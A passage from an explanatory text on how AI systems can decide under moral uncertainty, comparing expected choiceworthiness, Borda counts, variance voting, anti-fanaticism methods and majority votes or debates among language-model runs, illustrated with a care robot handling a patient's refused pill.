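The calculation above assumes that a point on D's scale is worth the same as a point on U's. Multiplying U's numbers by a hundred would change the robot's choice, even though it wouldn't change what U implies about the case, since R would still be 80% of the way from A to N.

| U's scores multiplied by | A | N | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.6 | 32.48 | A |
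| 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 | R |
| 1,000 | 40 | 600 | 512 | N |

Any of the three actions can win, depending on a conversion rate that neither theory supplies.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore ask how much information each theory's scores contain. On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps also mean something, as with temperatures in Celsius. On a ratio scale, zero is meaningful too. Whether scores can be compared between theories is a separate question, and a theory may not rank all the options, for example if it treats some values as incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues "divide and conquer", using a different method for each kind of information. They use expected choiceworthiness for theories whose gaps can be compared across theories, and methods borrowed from voting for the rest.

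### Why a vote, and why Borda

If theories only rank the options, the problem resembles an election in which the theories are the voters and each theory's vote is weighted by the designer's credence in it. *Ordinal Theories and the Social Choice Analogy*, the book's chapter on this comparison, first considers and rejects two simpler methods.

One is My Favourite Theory, under which the designer follows whichever theory she finds most credible. Here that is U, so the robot notifies the clinician. But suppose she realises that U has two versions, which agree about this case, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Her favourite theory is now D, so the robot accepts the refusal, even though she is no less confident that some version of U is right.

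The other is My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be the best. It avoids that problem because the two versions of U both support N. But it is plurality voting with credences in place of ballots, so it too can pick an option that theories with more than half the credence rank last.

The chapter settles on the Borda count, with each theory's points weighted by its credence. U ranks N > R > A and D ranks A > R > N, so the totals are:

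- A: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8
- N: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- R: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0

The robot notifies the clinician. Borda needs no conversion rate between theories, and it generally avoids options that some theories rank very low. Becoming more confident in a theory is like adding voters who share its ranking. Under Condorcet methods, this can change the outcome to an option that the theory ranks lower, which cannot happen under Borda.

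### Objections to Borda

One of two objections Tarsney (2019) raises in *Normative uncertainty and social choice* is that Borda seems to turn rankings into scores. It treats the step from N to R as equal to the step from R to A, although a purely ordinal theory assigns no size to either step.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it stops a voting rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. He relaxes the condition just enough to allow this, and proves that Borda is then the only rule that also satisfies several standard requirements. Human rankings are evidence of strength of preference, since someone who places many options between N and A probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other. An ordinal theory has no strengths of preference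 for a ranking to reveal, so Maskin's argument does little to answer Tarsney's.

Tarsney also objects that the result can depend on how the designer divides up the options. Suppose the designer lists a reminder after lunch and a reminder in the evening, and both theories rank the earlier one just ahead of the later one. The earlier reminder now gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 points, N gets 1.8, and the robot reminds the patient instead of reporting her. To fix this, MacAskill gives each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. Tarsney doubts that there is any natural way to assign sizes without making the result depend on irrelevant facts. Even obvious sizes may not help. If each reminder counts as half an option, and an option's score is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it, the earlier reminder still beats N by 0.5 to 0.4.

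Tarsney prefers a Condorcet method called the McKelvey uncovered set. Roughly, one option covers another if it wins their head-to-head contest and does at least as well against every other option, and the rule permits every option that nothing covers. In the robot's case it permits only N, however many reminders are on the list. But with just two theories, the more credible one decides every head-to-head contest, so this method gives D no influence. If the theories produce a Condorcet cycle, the rule permits all three options in it, and the robot still needs a way to choose.

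### Using the sizes of the gaps

Borda scores don't reflect that R is nearly as good as the best option under both theories. Variance voting, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss for interval scales, uses this information without needing a conversion rate. It rescales the theories' scores to have the same spread, then weights them by the credence in each theory.

U's mean score is (0 + 1 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. A is 0.6 below the mean, N is 0.4 above it and R is 0.2 above it. The variance is the average of the squares of these differences:

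(0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.187.

Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.432. D's mean is 60, with A 40 above it, N 60 below it and R 20 above it, so the variance is

(1,600 + 3,600 + 400) / 3 = 1,867,

and the standard deviation is 43.2. The designer divides each difference from the mean by the theory's standard deviation.

| | A | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, rescaled | −1.39 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
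| D, rescaled | 0.93 | −1.39 | 0.46 |
| Total with credences 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.46 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The robot reminds the patient. Multiplying U's original scores by 100 or 1,000 would make no difference.

The same two theories and credences produced three different actions because the methods make different assumptions. Expected choiceworthiness uses the raw numbers, so it treats D's gap between A and N as a hundred times as important as U's. Borda assumes that only the order is meaningful. Variance voting assumes that the relative sizes of the gaps within a theory are meaningful but their absolute sizes are not, and that every theory should have the same spread. This last assumption is a claim about fairness that a designer could reject. If U really implied that the choice hardly mattered, rescaling would exaggerate how much the choice matters according to U.

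This exaggeration can do damage over several decisions. Suppose the designer's credences are 0.6 in U and 0.4 in D on Monday, and something she learns overnight reverses them. On Monday the robot can take an action that is 1 point better according to U but 10 points worse according to D. On Tuesday it can take one that is 1 point better according to D but 10 points worse according to U. When there are only two options, a method that rescales within each decision makes every gap the same size, so the robot follows the more credible theory each day and takes both actions. According to both theories, the result is 9 points worse than if it had taken neither. My Favourite Theory and Borda lead to the same result.

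Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that this kind of failure generally affects methods that avoid comparing theories, including Borda and variance normalisation. In this example, a designer could avoid it by calculating one spread for each theory across both days. The 10-point gaps would then count ten times as much as the 1-point gaps, and the robot would take neither action.

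### Votes with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted these ideas to systems that make a series of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the theories shared a scale, the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′ could simply be the expected choiceworthiness,

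R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ is its score. Since the theories may share no scale, Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle of proportional say. Each theory gets the same voting budget and pays the same price for its votes, and the system then multiplies its votes by its credence.

The first method, Nash voting, applies this principle directly. A separate learning program represents each theory and, at every step, casts votes for or against each action, in any amount, drawing on a budget that has to last the whole episode. The system takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each program learns to vote for the best results by its own theory, given how the others vote, and training is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium among them.

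In the refusal case, there is one decision and each program has one vote. U's program casts its whole vote for N, which gets 0.6. D's program can give A at most 0.4. If it casts its whole vote against N instead, N still leads by 0.2. N therefore wins either way, and R gets no votes.

Their second method extends variance voting to sequences of actions, so a theory's evaluation of an action must include what happens afterwards. Ecoffet and Lehman define Qᵢ(s, a) as the expected total choiceworthiness, under theory i, if the system takes action a now and then follows the compromise policy. A reminder has less value under D if the robot is likely to report the patient after lunch anyway, so a calculation that assumed the robot would follow D from then on would overestimate that value.

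With k available actions, the average value of a situation according to theory i is

μᵢ(s) = (1/k) Σₐ Qᵢ(s, a).

The variance of theory i is the average spread around that value over all the situations s that the system meets:

σᵢ² = average over s of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

The system then takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions. This is the same calculation as in the table above, except that the spread comes from many situations instead of one. The system computes each theory's votes from its actual values, so there is no room for tactical voting.

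### Trolleys on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley is about to hit X people. The agent can do nothing or divert the trolley onto a track where it will hit one person. Their utilitarian theory counts all harms, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X. Their deontological theory counts only harms that the agent causes, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0.

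Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the decision regardless of X, the number of people on the track, although one would expect the case for diverting to grow with X. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw stakes insensitivity. It arises because unused votes have no value after the episode ends, so each program uses all of its votes on the single decision. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and did not know how many people the second would threaten, the programs saved some of their votes if the first case was minor, so the stakes began to affect the outcome. Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single trolley, because it measured each case against a spread taken from many cases.

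A second experiment added a middle option. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, diverting is nearly the best option for the utilitarian theory and a mild wrong for the deontological one. But apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting always chose either to push the man or to do nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw "no compromise", and it is also why R got nothing in the refusal case. Part of the cause is that each program has full information about which opponent it faces. When they trained the programs against opponents whose theory varied at random, Nash voting sometimes chose to divert. Variance voting chose to divert whenever the two credences were fairly close.

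Variance voting failed a third test, which added a "doomsday" option that would harm a great many people. This option scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The system never chose it, but adding it made the system do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley.

For example, suppose X is 10 and the credence in utilitarianism is 0.6. Without the doomsday option, rescaling within the case gives both theories the same gap between diverting and doing nothing, so the agent diverts. Adding the doomsday option raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores to 139, which shrinks their gap of 9 points to 0.065. The deontological standard deviation becomes 4.5, so its gap of 1 point shrinks only to 0.22. After weighting by credence, the gap is 0.089 in favor of doing nothing and 0.039 in favor of diverting, so the agent does nothing. Nash voting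 avoided this problem because neither program needed to use votes against an option that nobody supported.

Ecoffet and Lehman do not recommend one method over the other. Nash voting was also often hard to train to a stable result. Sensitivity to irrelevant options is a serious fault in a care robot, since software that writes its own list of actions may well add something absurd, such as calling the police. A designer can delete options that every theory ranks below another, which would handle the doomsday case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to subtler cases. Their test worlds are tiny, and they wrote the scores by hand. A real robot would first have to recognise a harm or a broken promise.

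### Who wrote the theories

The choice of method matters less if the theories themselves are badly specified. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, ran into this problem when they tried out Borda on the Moral Machine data. They took the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas exactly once and checked how often each person's choices fitted six principles:

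- Sentient utilitarianism saves the most lives, including animals.
- Classical utilitarianism saves the most human lives.
- Hedonistic utilitarianism saves the most years of human life.
- Agent-centred deontology sacrifices the car's passengers before pedestrians.
- Patient-centred deontology does the same but, where that is impossible, forbids swerving.
- Contractarian deontology saves pedestrians who are crossing legally.

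These figures served as credences and determined how many seats each principle got in an imaginary parliament of 100 members. The parliament then decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by My Favourite Theory or by Borda. With only two options per dilemma, Borda was distinctive in letting members give an option 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 for cases their principle did not cover.

Borda appeared to do well on average, as measured by how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. But the results varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle, and Kuilman and colleagues decline to claim that Borda is better. They argue that the outcome depends heavily on how they formulated the principles. To count years of life, for example, they assumed that children are 10, seniors are 60 and everyone lives to 85. Classical utilitarianism saves two seniors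 rather than one child, while the hedonistic version saves the child, who has 75 years left compared with the seniors' combined 50. They left out virtue ethics because they found it too hard to formalise.

The number of versions of a theory also affects its share of the seats. If all six principles had equal credence, the three utilitarian ones would hold half the seats. Adding a fourth utilitarian principle with the same credence would give them a majority of four sevenths, even though no respondent had changed her mind. The figures may also not be credences, because someone who saves a child out of affection for children fits hedonistic utilitarianism perfectly without believing in it.

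*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* represents utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics with three copies of a language model called DeBERTa, trained on examples labelled for those theories. Its system first merges theories that share a scale, then gives Borda scores to theories that only rank options, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, and adds up the results weighted by credence. The paper gives all three theories equal weight because surveyed philosophers divide almost evenly between them.

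On a test of everyday moral judgements, the combined system was right 82.3% of the time. The separate models scored 76.5% (utilitarianism), 71.5% (deontology) and 77.1% (virtue ethics). This shows that the three models make different mistakes and that combining them cancels out some of these. The result is weaker evidence about ethical theories, because crowdworkers wrote the training examples, and the ratings in the utilitarian examples covered the well-being of one person, not of everyone affected. The test also measured agreement with common sense, which the system was meant to be able to correct, and included no real dilemmas.

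The system calculates the standard deviation from the options available in each decision. With two options, this gives every theory an equal gap between them, so the system follows the option that two of the three models favour. An earlier proposal would measure the spread over a fixed, representative set of actions. This would preserve differences in stakes and stop a doomsday option from distorting them, but nobody has a good way of choosing that set.

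Three doctoral students in philosophy compared the combined system with Delphi, a model trained directly on people's moral judgements. They agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and with Delphi on 13, a negligible difference. All three said that neither would help an expert in ethics, because neither gives reasons for its answers.

### When a small credence decides everything

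In the refusal case, D prevailed under expected choiceworthiness with a credence of 0.4. It would still win with a credence of 0.04, since A would score 4, R 3.97 and N 0.96. Even a credence of 0.003 in D would change the robot's choice from N to R. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that the designer barely believes dominates the decision because its stakes are enormous.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person. Four people live in the left room and have an even chance of being at home. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.99, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. Under deontology, which has a credence of 0.01, abandoning a person in plain sight is almost unthinkable, so going left scores −10,000 and going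 right scores −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

They define the problem precisely. A method is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions the designer starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that fix the final ranking by themselves, against the ranking that the original theories would produce. Expected choiceworthiness turns out to be k-fanatical for every k, however small. They propose two replacements:

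- The trimmed mean discards the most extreme scores for each action, up to a total credence of k at each end, before averaging. It is not fanatical up to k, but it is for anything larger.
- The highest median picks the action with the best credence-weighted median score, and is never fanatical.

The trimmed mean and the median both send the firefighting robot to the left. In the refusal case, trimming 10% at each end removes neither theory, so the robot still accepts the refusal. The median is theory U's value, because U has more than half the credence, so under the median the robot notifies the clinician.

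Each remedy has a drawback. With the median, a theory with a credence above 0.5 determines the result alone, no matter what is at stake. With 10% trimming, a theory with extreme scores may have no effect at a credence of 0.10 but determine the result at 0.11. Szabo and colleagues suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise.

Variance voting also sends the firefighting robot to the left, because rescaling removes the advantage of large numbers. Szabo and colleagues object that some differences in stakes are real and that a designer should not normalise them away. Their example is the ban on torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences. The disagreement is about what D's 100 points mean. If they are only a choice of units, rescaling loses nothing. If they represent a judgement that betraying a patient is a hundred times worse than leaving her pill untaken, rescaling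 removes what D's supporters care about. Letting a small credence decide can also be reasonable, much as it is reasonable to insure a house against an unlikely fire.

### Every theory prefers left, the robot goes right

So far, each theory has had one credence for the whole decision. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that this ignores relevant circumstances. A small robot in a burning building cannot predict distant consequences well, so it should perhaps trust a utilitarian score less when that score depends on such predictions. They let the credence in a theory vary between actions. For each action, the robot multiplies its credence in each theory by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they add to 1.

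In one example, the room on the left contains scarce insulin in a country under blockade, and the room on the right contains an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates utility, has a credence of 0.4. It scores the left room at 4 and the right at 3, so both theories favour the left.

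The robot's calculations are unreliable, so it gives them a factor of 0.1. Both theories rely on calculation for the left room, so their credences shrink equally and return to 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism instead relies on a simple rule to save lives, which has a factor of 1, so the credences become 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13 and 0.40 / 0.46 = 0.87.

- Left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
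- Right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot goes right, although both theories favour going left. This violates weak Pareto, which ordinary expected choiceworthiness always satisfies because it uses the same credences for every action.

Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem arises whenever context can shift the credences freely for each action and the method responds to scores across theories. Suppose every theory scores b above a, but one theory's score for a is higher than another theory's score for b. Context can then put nearly all the weight on the first theory when judging a and on the second when judging b, so a wins.

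Szabo and Modgil recognise this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. They cite the well-known example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had the higher admission rate in most of the largest departments but the lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the robot judges the left room mainly by a theory that gives low scores and the right room mainly by one that gives high scores. They conclude that the violation is acceptable and that it exposes the limits of methods that ignore context.

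That conclusion is open to question. Suppose we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, making them 1 and 0. On an interval scale, this doesn't change the theory, and with one set of credences it could not change the result. But with a separate set for each action, left now scores 1 and right 0, so the reversal disappears. The method therefore requires the theories' scales to share a zero point as well as a unit, while expected choiceworthiness requires only a shared unit.

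The robot's doubts about the blockade are also doubts about facts, which MacAskill and colleagues separate from moral uncertainty. A utilitarian who distrusts a forecast is still a utilitarian, but she lowers her estimate of how much good the insulin will do and may favour the patient for that reason. A robot with little computing power may be unable to revise its estimates properly, and reducing its credence in utilitarianism is then a crude substitute. A designer who uses this substitute can still have the robot discard any option if another scores higher under every theory, before it applies the adjusted credences.

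## Letting several runs of a language model vote

A designer who gives ethical theories votes has to write down how each theory scores each option. With a language model, she can instead describe the refused pill in ordinary words and ask whether the robot should accept the refusal (A), notify the clinician (N) or remind the patient later (R). But the model may give a different answer if she asks the same question again.

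Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each randomly chosen word changes the probabilities of the words that follow. A run that happens to begin with the patient's lucidity will probably go on to her right to refuse and end at A, while one that begins with the stroke risk is more likely to end at N. A designer can reduce the randomness until the model nearly always picks the most likely word, but the runs will then nearly always agree even when the decision is close.

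The simplest way to form a panel is to ask one model the same question several times and count the answers, a method known as self-consistency. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early result in which this method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, by 17.9 points without retraining. The gain tends to shrink as a model becomes more accurate. A designer can also give the runs different roles, such as nurse, clinician and patient's advocate, or put the question to models from different developers. If the roles are ethical theories, the panel becomes a version of the vote between theories. All these panels count only the final verdicts, not the reasoning behind them.

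### The jury theorem

The usual argument for such a panel is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and an odd number of voters each independently choose the right answer with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, the majority of a panel of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows. If p is below 1/2, that probability approaches 0.

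Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation for other panels gives:

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
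| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |

With three or more options, a panel can choose the right answer even if each voter is right less than half the time, provided the right answer is the most likely one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove a version of this for language models in *Debate or Vote*. Their guarantee applies when the number of runs exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. For three options and a lead of ten percentage points, that means more than 300 runs. This bound is conservative, and they give a sharper one for small panels, but a narrow lead always requires many runs.

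### When voters share their mistakes

Language models most obviously violate the assumption that voters are independent. If five voters are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time, so the panel is no more accurate than one voter.

Most panels fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' chances of being right, the share of right votes among N voters has a variance of

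p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that this variance does not shrink to zero as the number of voters, N, grows unless the correlation between them, ρ, is zero. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses this as an effective number of voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, ten voters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98, and the effective number never exceeds two however many voters are added.

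Runs of one model tend to get the same cases wrong, even though chance works separately in each run. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on six easy cases in ten and 40% of the time on the other four, which are hard. Overall it is right 70% of the time, like the voters in the table. On two-option questions, a majority vote raises this only to 72.4% with three runs and 72.2% with five. A very large panel gets almost every easy case right and almost every hard case wrong, so its accuracy falls to about 60%. In general, as more runs vote, accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the model's most common answer is right.

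A majority vote among different models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with known answers. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the right answer because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

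*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. If errors were independent, the best panel would contain the most accurate models, but correlated errors complicate the choice. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a panel with an average accuracy of 81% gets a question wrong because nearly all its GPT models share an error pattern, while a panel from several model families, averaging 72%, gets it right.

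### What "right" means for an ethical question

The jury theorem assumes a right answer, and people dispute whether the case of the lucid patient has one. If moral questions do have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, the theorem applies in principle. But the designer has no correct answers to check her model against, so she can't tell whether it is right 70% of the time or 40%. A bigger panel makes the majority more likely to be right in the first case and less likely in the second. The models have also learned from much of the same text, so they may share its moral mistakes.

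She could instead count an answer as right if it matches what a chosen group would decide, such as most of the hospital's patients. She can measure this by putting the same cases to the patients and the models. But the panel then only predicts the result of a poll, and the earlier questions about whom to poll still apply. If the patients split 55 to 45, a panel that always returns the majority view gets a perfect score without showing that 45% disagreed.

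The least ambitious standard for judging a vote is whether it finds the model's own most common answer. More runs make this more likely, whether or not anyone should follow that answer. This is still of some use to a hospital, because two patients in the same situation are less likely to get different treatment by chance.

### Voting against debate

Models can also read one another's answers and revise their own before voting. Choi and colleagues tested whether this kind of debate improves on a vote that counts only the answers given before any discussion. They used five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B, on seven sets of questions. In some debates each copy saw every other copy's answer, in others it saw only a few, and in the rest a central copy combined the answers. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds.

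| Test and model | One copy | Best debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests, Qwen | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Average of seven tests, Llama | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Human preferences, Qwen | 47.7% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| Human preferences, Llama | 44.4% | 54.0% | 49.7% |

Averaged over seven tests, the vote scored higher than the best of nine kinds of debate, even though picking the best kind afterwards favors debate. Six of the tests cover arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense, where an examiner can mark the answers. The seventh, HH-RLHF, is a collection of paired answers in which people marked the one they preferred. It comes closest to testing a question of values, and some kinds of debate did better than the vote on it. But every score on that test was near the 50% expected from guessing, so this is weak evidence for using debate on moral questions.

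Choi and colleagues explain the overall result with a model of how opinions change. Suppose a copy's belief is like an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers from copies like itself and adds a matching ball for each. Four right answers would raise its belief in the right answer to 7/10, and two would lower it to 5/10. On average three of the five are right, which leaves it at 6/10. Debate can therefore move a copy either way but does not improve its expected accuracy. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

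This explanation assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. Debate should help where good arguments do persuade people or models. On medical questions, debate beat the vote with Qwen, 81.6% to 79.4%, but the vote did better with Llama. Choi and colleagues also tried letting a copy keep its answer whenever it matched the majority. That raised Qwen's average in two-round debates from 73% to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

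In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that have discussed a problem should then vote or keep talking until enough of them agree. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with an expert role, discussed every problem. Voting did better on three reasoning tests, by an average of 13.2 points, and consensus did better on three knowledge tests, by an average of 2.8.

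The larger figure overstates the advantage of voting. Voting beat consensus by 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but by only 0.2 on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning. On the mysteries, the small model often failed to follow the instructions under consensus. The 70-billion-parameter version followed them, and the large advantage disappeared. None of the six tests measured moral reasoning, so these results do not show that voting suits it.

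Some of their other findings matter more for an ethical panel. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of discussions because the copies tended to approve everything, even though the method had seemed suited to voters who judge actions as permissible or not. On StrategyQA, adding copies raised accuracy slightly, but adding rounds of discussion lowered it. Having each copy draft its own answer before seeing the others' added 3.3 points on average, and showing the copies one another's solutions without discussion added 7.4.

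These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and stronger models may debate better. But Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B and again found that debate and voting performed about equally well.

### Language-model ballots on moral questions

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had language models vote on a moral question. Five simulated agents shared a fishery, and a proposed law would permanently remove one of them. The law's wording changed only in the name of the agent to be removed, which was either the voter or a peer. Rehm also varied the supply of fish and the notes that preceded the ballot, and ran the models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

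For five models, Rehm could match ballots that differed only in reasoning mode. Among 1,800 matched pairs, extended reasoning changed 252 votes from no to yes and 124 from yes to no.

| Supply of fish | No to yes | Yes to no | Net change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty for all five | 38 | 50 | −2.0 points |
| Just enough for five | 108 | 50 | +9.7 points |
| Enough for only four | 106 | 24 | +13.7 points |

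Some votes would have changed on any second run, but chance alone should change about as many in each direction. With extended reasoning, the models voted to remove an agent more often when fish were scarce and slightly less often when removal would save nobody. This is an improvement if only consequences matter, but it makes the votes worse if expelling an innocent member is wrong whatever the consequences. In 94% of the changes from no to yes, the models reported an ethical concern both with and without extended reasoning, so they had not overlooked the harm when they answered without it.

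The notes had a larger effect. When there were only enough fish for four agents, agents approved their own removal on 91% of ballots that began with a note about duty to the community, and on 2.5% of ballots that began with a note about self-interest. The note about duty also endorsed hard choices and promised that sacrifice would bring benefits, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit. Even so, whoever writes the introduction to a ballot may influence the result more than the whole panel does.

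When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted five times on each ballot without extended reasoning, neither model changed its vote between repeats, so repeating the question gave no more information than asking it once.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people. Each question gave the age, drinking habits and number of dependents of two patients who needed the same kidney. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered 14 such questions 60 times each. People chose the patient whom most other people rejected in 17.31% of their answers. Repeated runs of a single model went against the majority of that model's runs in between 0.24% and 6.19% of answers.

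The models usually agreed with most people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed when considerations conflicted. In a second set of comparisons, people tended to put age before drinking habits, while many models put drinking habits first and the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most questions, but the models hardly used it.

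Sixty matching answers show that a model is consistent, but not that the case is easy or that people would agree about it. A model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily wrong, since Dickerson and colleagues note that such cases often have no single correct answer. A hospital that wants its panel of model runs to represent its patients has a clearer reason to object, because the panel would leave out some patients' views.

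### Judging a panel before using it

A designer can start with cases that have agreed answers, such as refusals covered by a standing instruction or cases on which experienced nurses were unanimous. The designer can then measure how often each member of the panel is right and whether the vote beats the best member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures shared error as how often two models agree when both are wrong, and the designer can do the same with these cases. With three options, two unrelated models that are both wrong would agree about half the time if the two wrong answers were equally likely. If they agree 90% of the time when both are wrong, the second model adds little. Errors may coincide more or less often on real dilemmas, where the designer has no agreed answers to check against.

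For the dilemmas themselves, she can vary whatever should make no moral difference. Dickerson and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two patients changed a model's preferred patient in up to 36% of questions, though for some models it changed nothing. Three options have six possible orders. With four fair descriptions of the same facts, that makes 24 ballots from each model. One model's ballots might look like this:

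| Description | A | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral summary | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Patient's wish for privacy first | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stroke risk first | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Patient's own account | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 3 |

N wins by one vote, but the result depends on how the case is described. If the designer had used only the version that puts the stroke risk first, the model's votes would have looked unanimous. The robot should treat the case as unsettled and ask a nurse.

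The system should record how the votes split as well as which answer won, and it should do so before the models see one another's answers. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that standard measures of a model's uncertainty can become less reliable when applied to the final answer of a debate, even if the debate raises accuracy. The paper used questions with known answers and scored each measure by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as less certain than a right one, so guessing scores 50%. The best existing measures averaged 63% and 65% with the two models tested. Averaging the models' confidence over every round of the debate gave 70% and 71%, and a version that also weighed the credibility of the other models' answers gave 75% and 74%.

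The threshold for calling a nurse should be tested separately. The designer can take past cases, compare the panel's splits with disagreements among clinicians, and see how many contested cases a two-thirds rule would have caught. The two probably won't match closely. Dickerson and colleagues trained several models on 3,960 human decisions, including some coin flips, and the models became more hesitant. But over 60% of their hesitant answers were in cases where the person had been decisive, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had hesitated.

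Disagreement among the runs is therefore a good reason to ask a human, but a unanimous vote does little to justify skipping human review. A hospital can require human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as reporting a lucid patient against her wishes, however the runs vote.

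## Voting on reasons or on conclusions

In the previous sections, voters chose what the robot should do. A hospital can instead ask them about the reasons for acting and let their answers determine the action. The two methods can give opposite results even when every voter reasons correctly.

Suppose the hospital lets the robot notify the clinician without the patient's consent if and only if serious harm is likely and the patient lacks the capacity to refuse. Three nurses, Ines, Omar and Lena, accept this rule and assess the case.

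| | Serious harm likely? | Lacks capacity? | Notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition is accepted by a majority of the nurses, so under the hospital's rule the robot must notify the clinician. Yet two of the three nurses think it should not, because only Ines belongs to both majorities. As in a Condorcet cycle, the majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each voter's are consistent.

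### A problem from the courts

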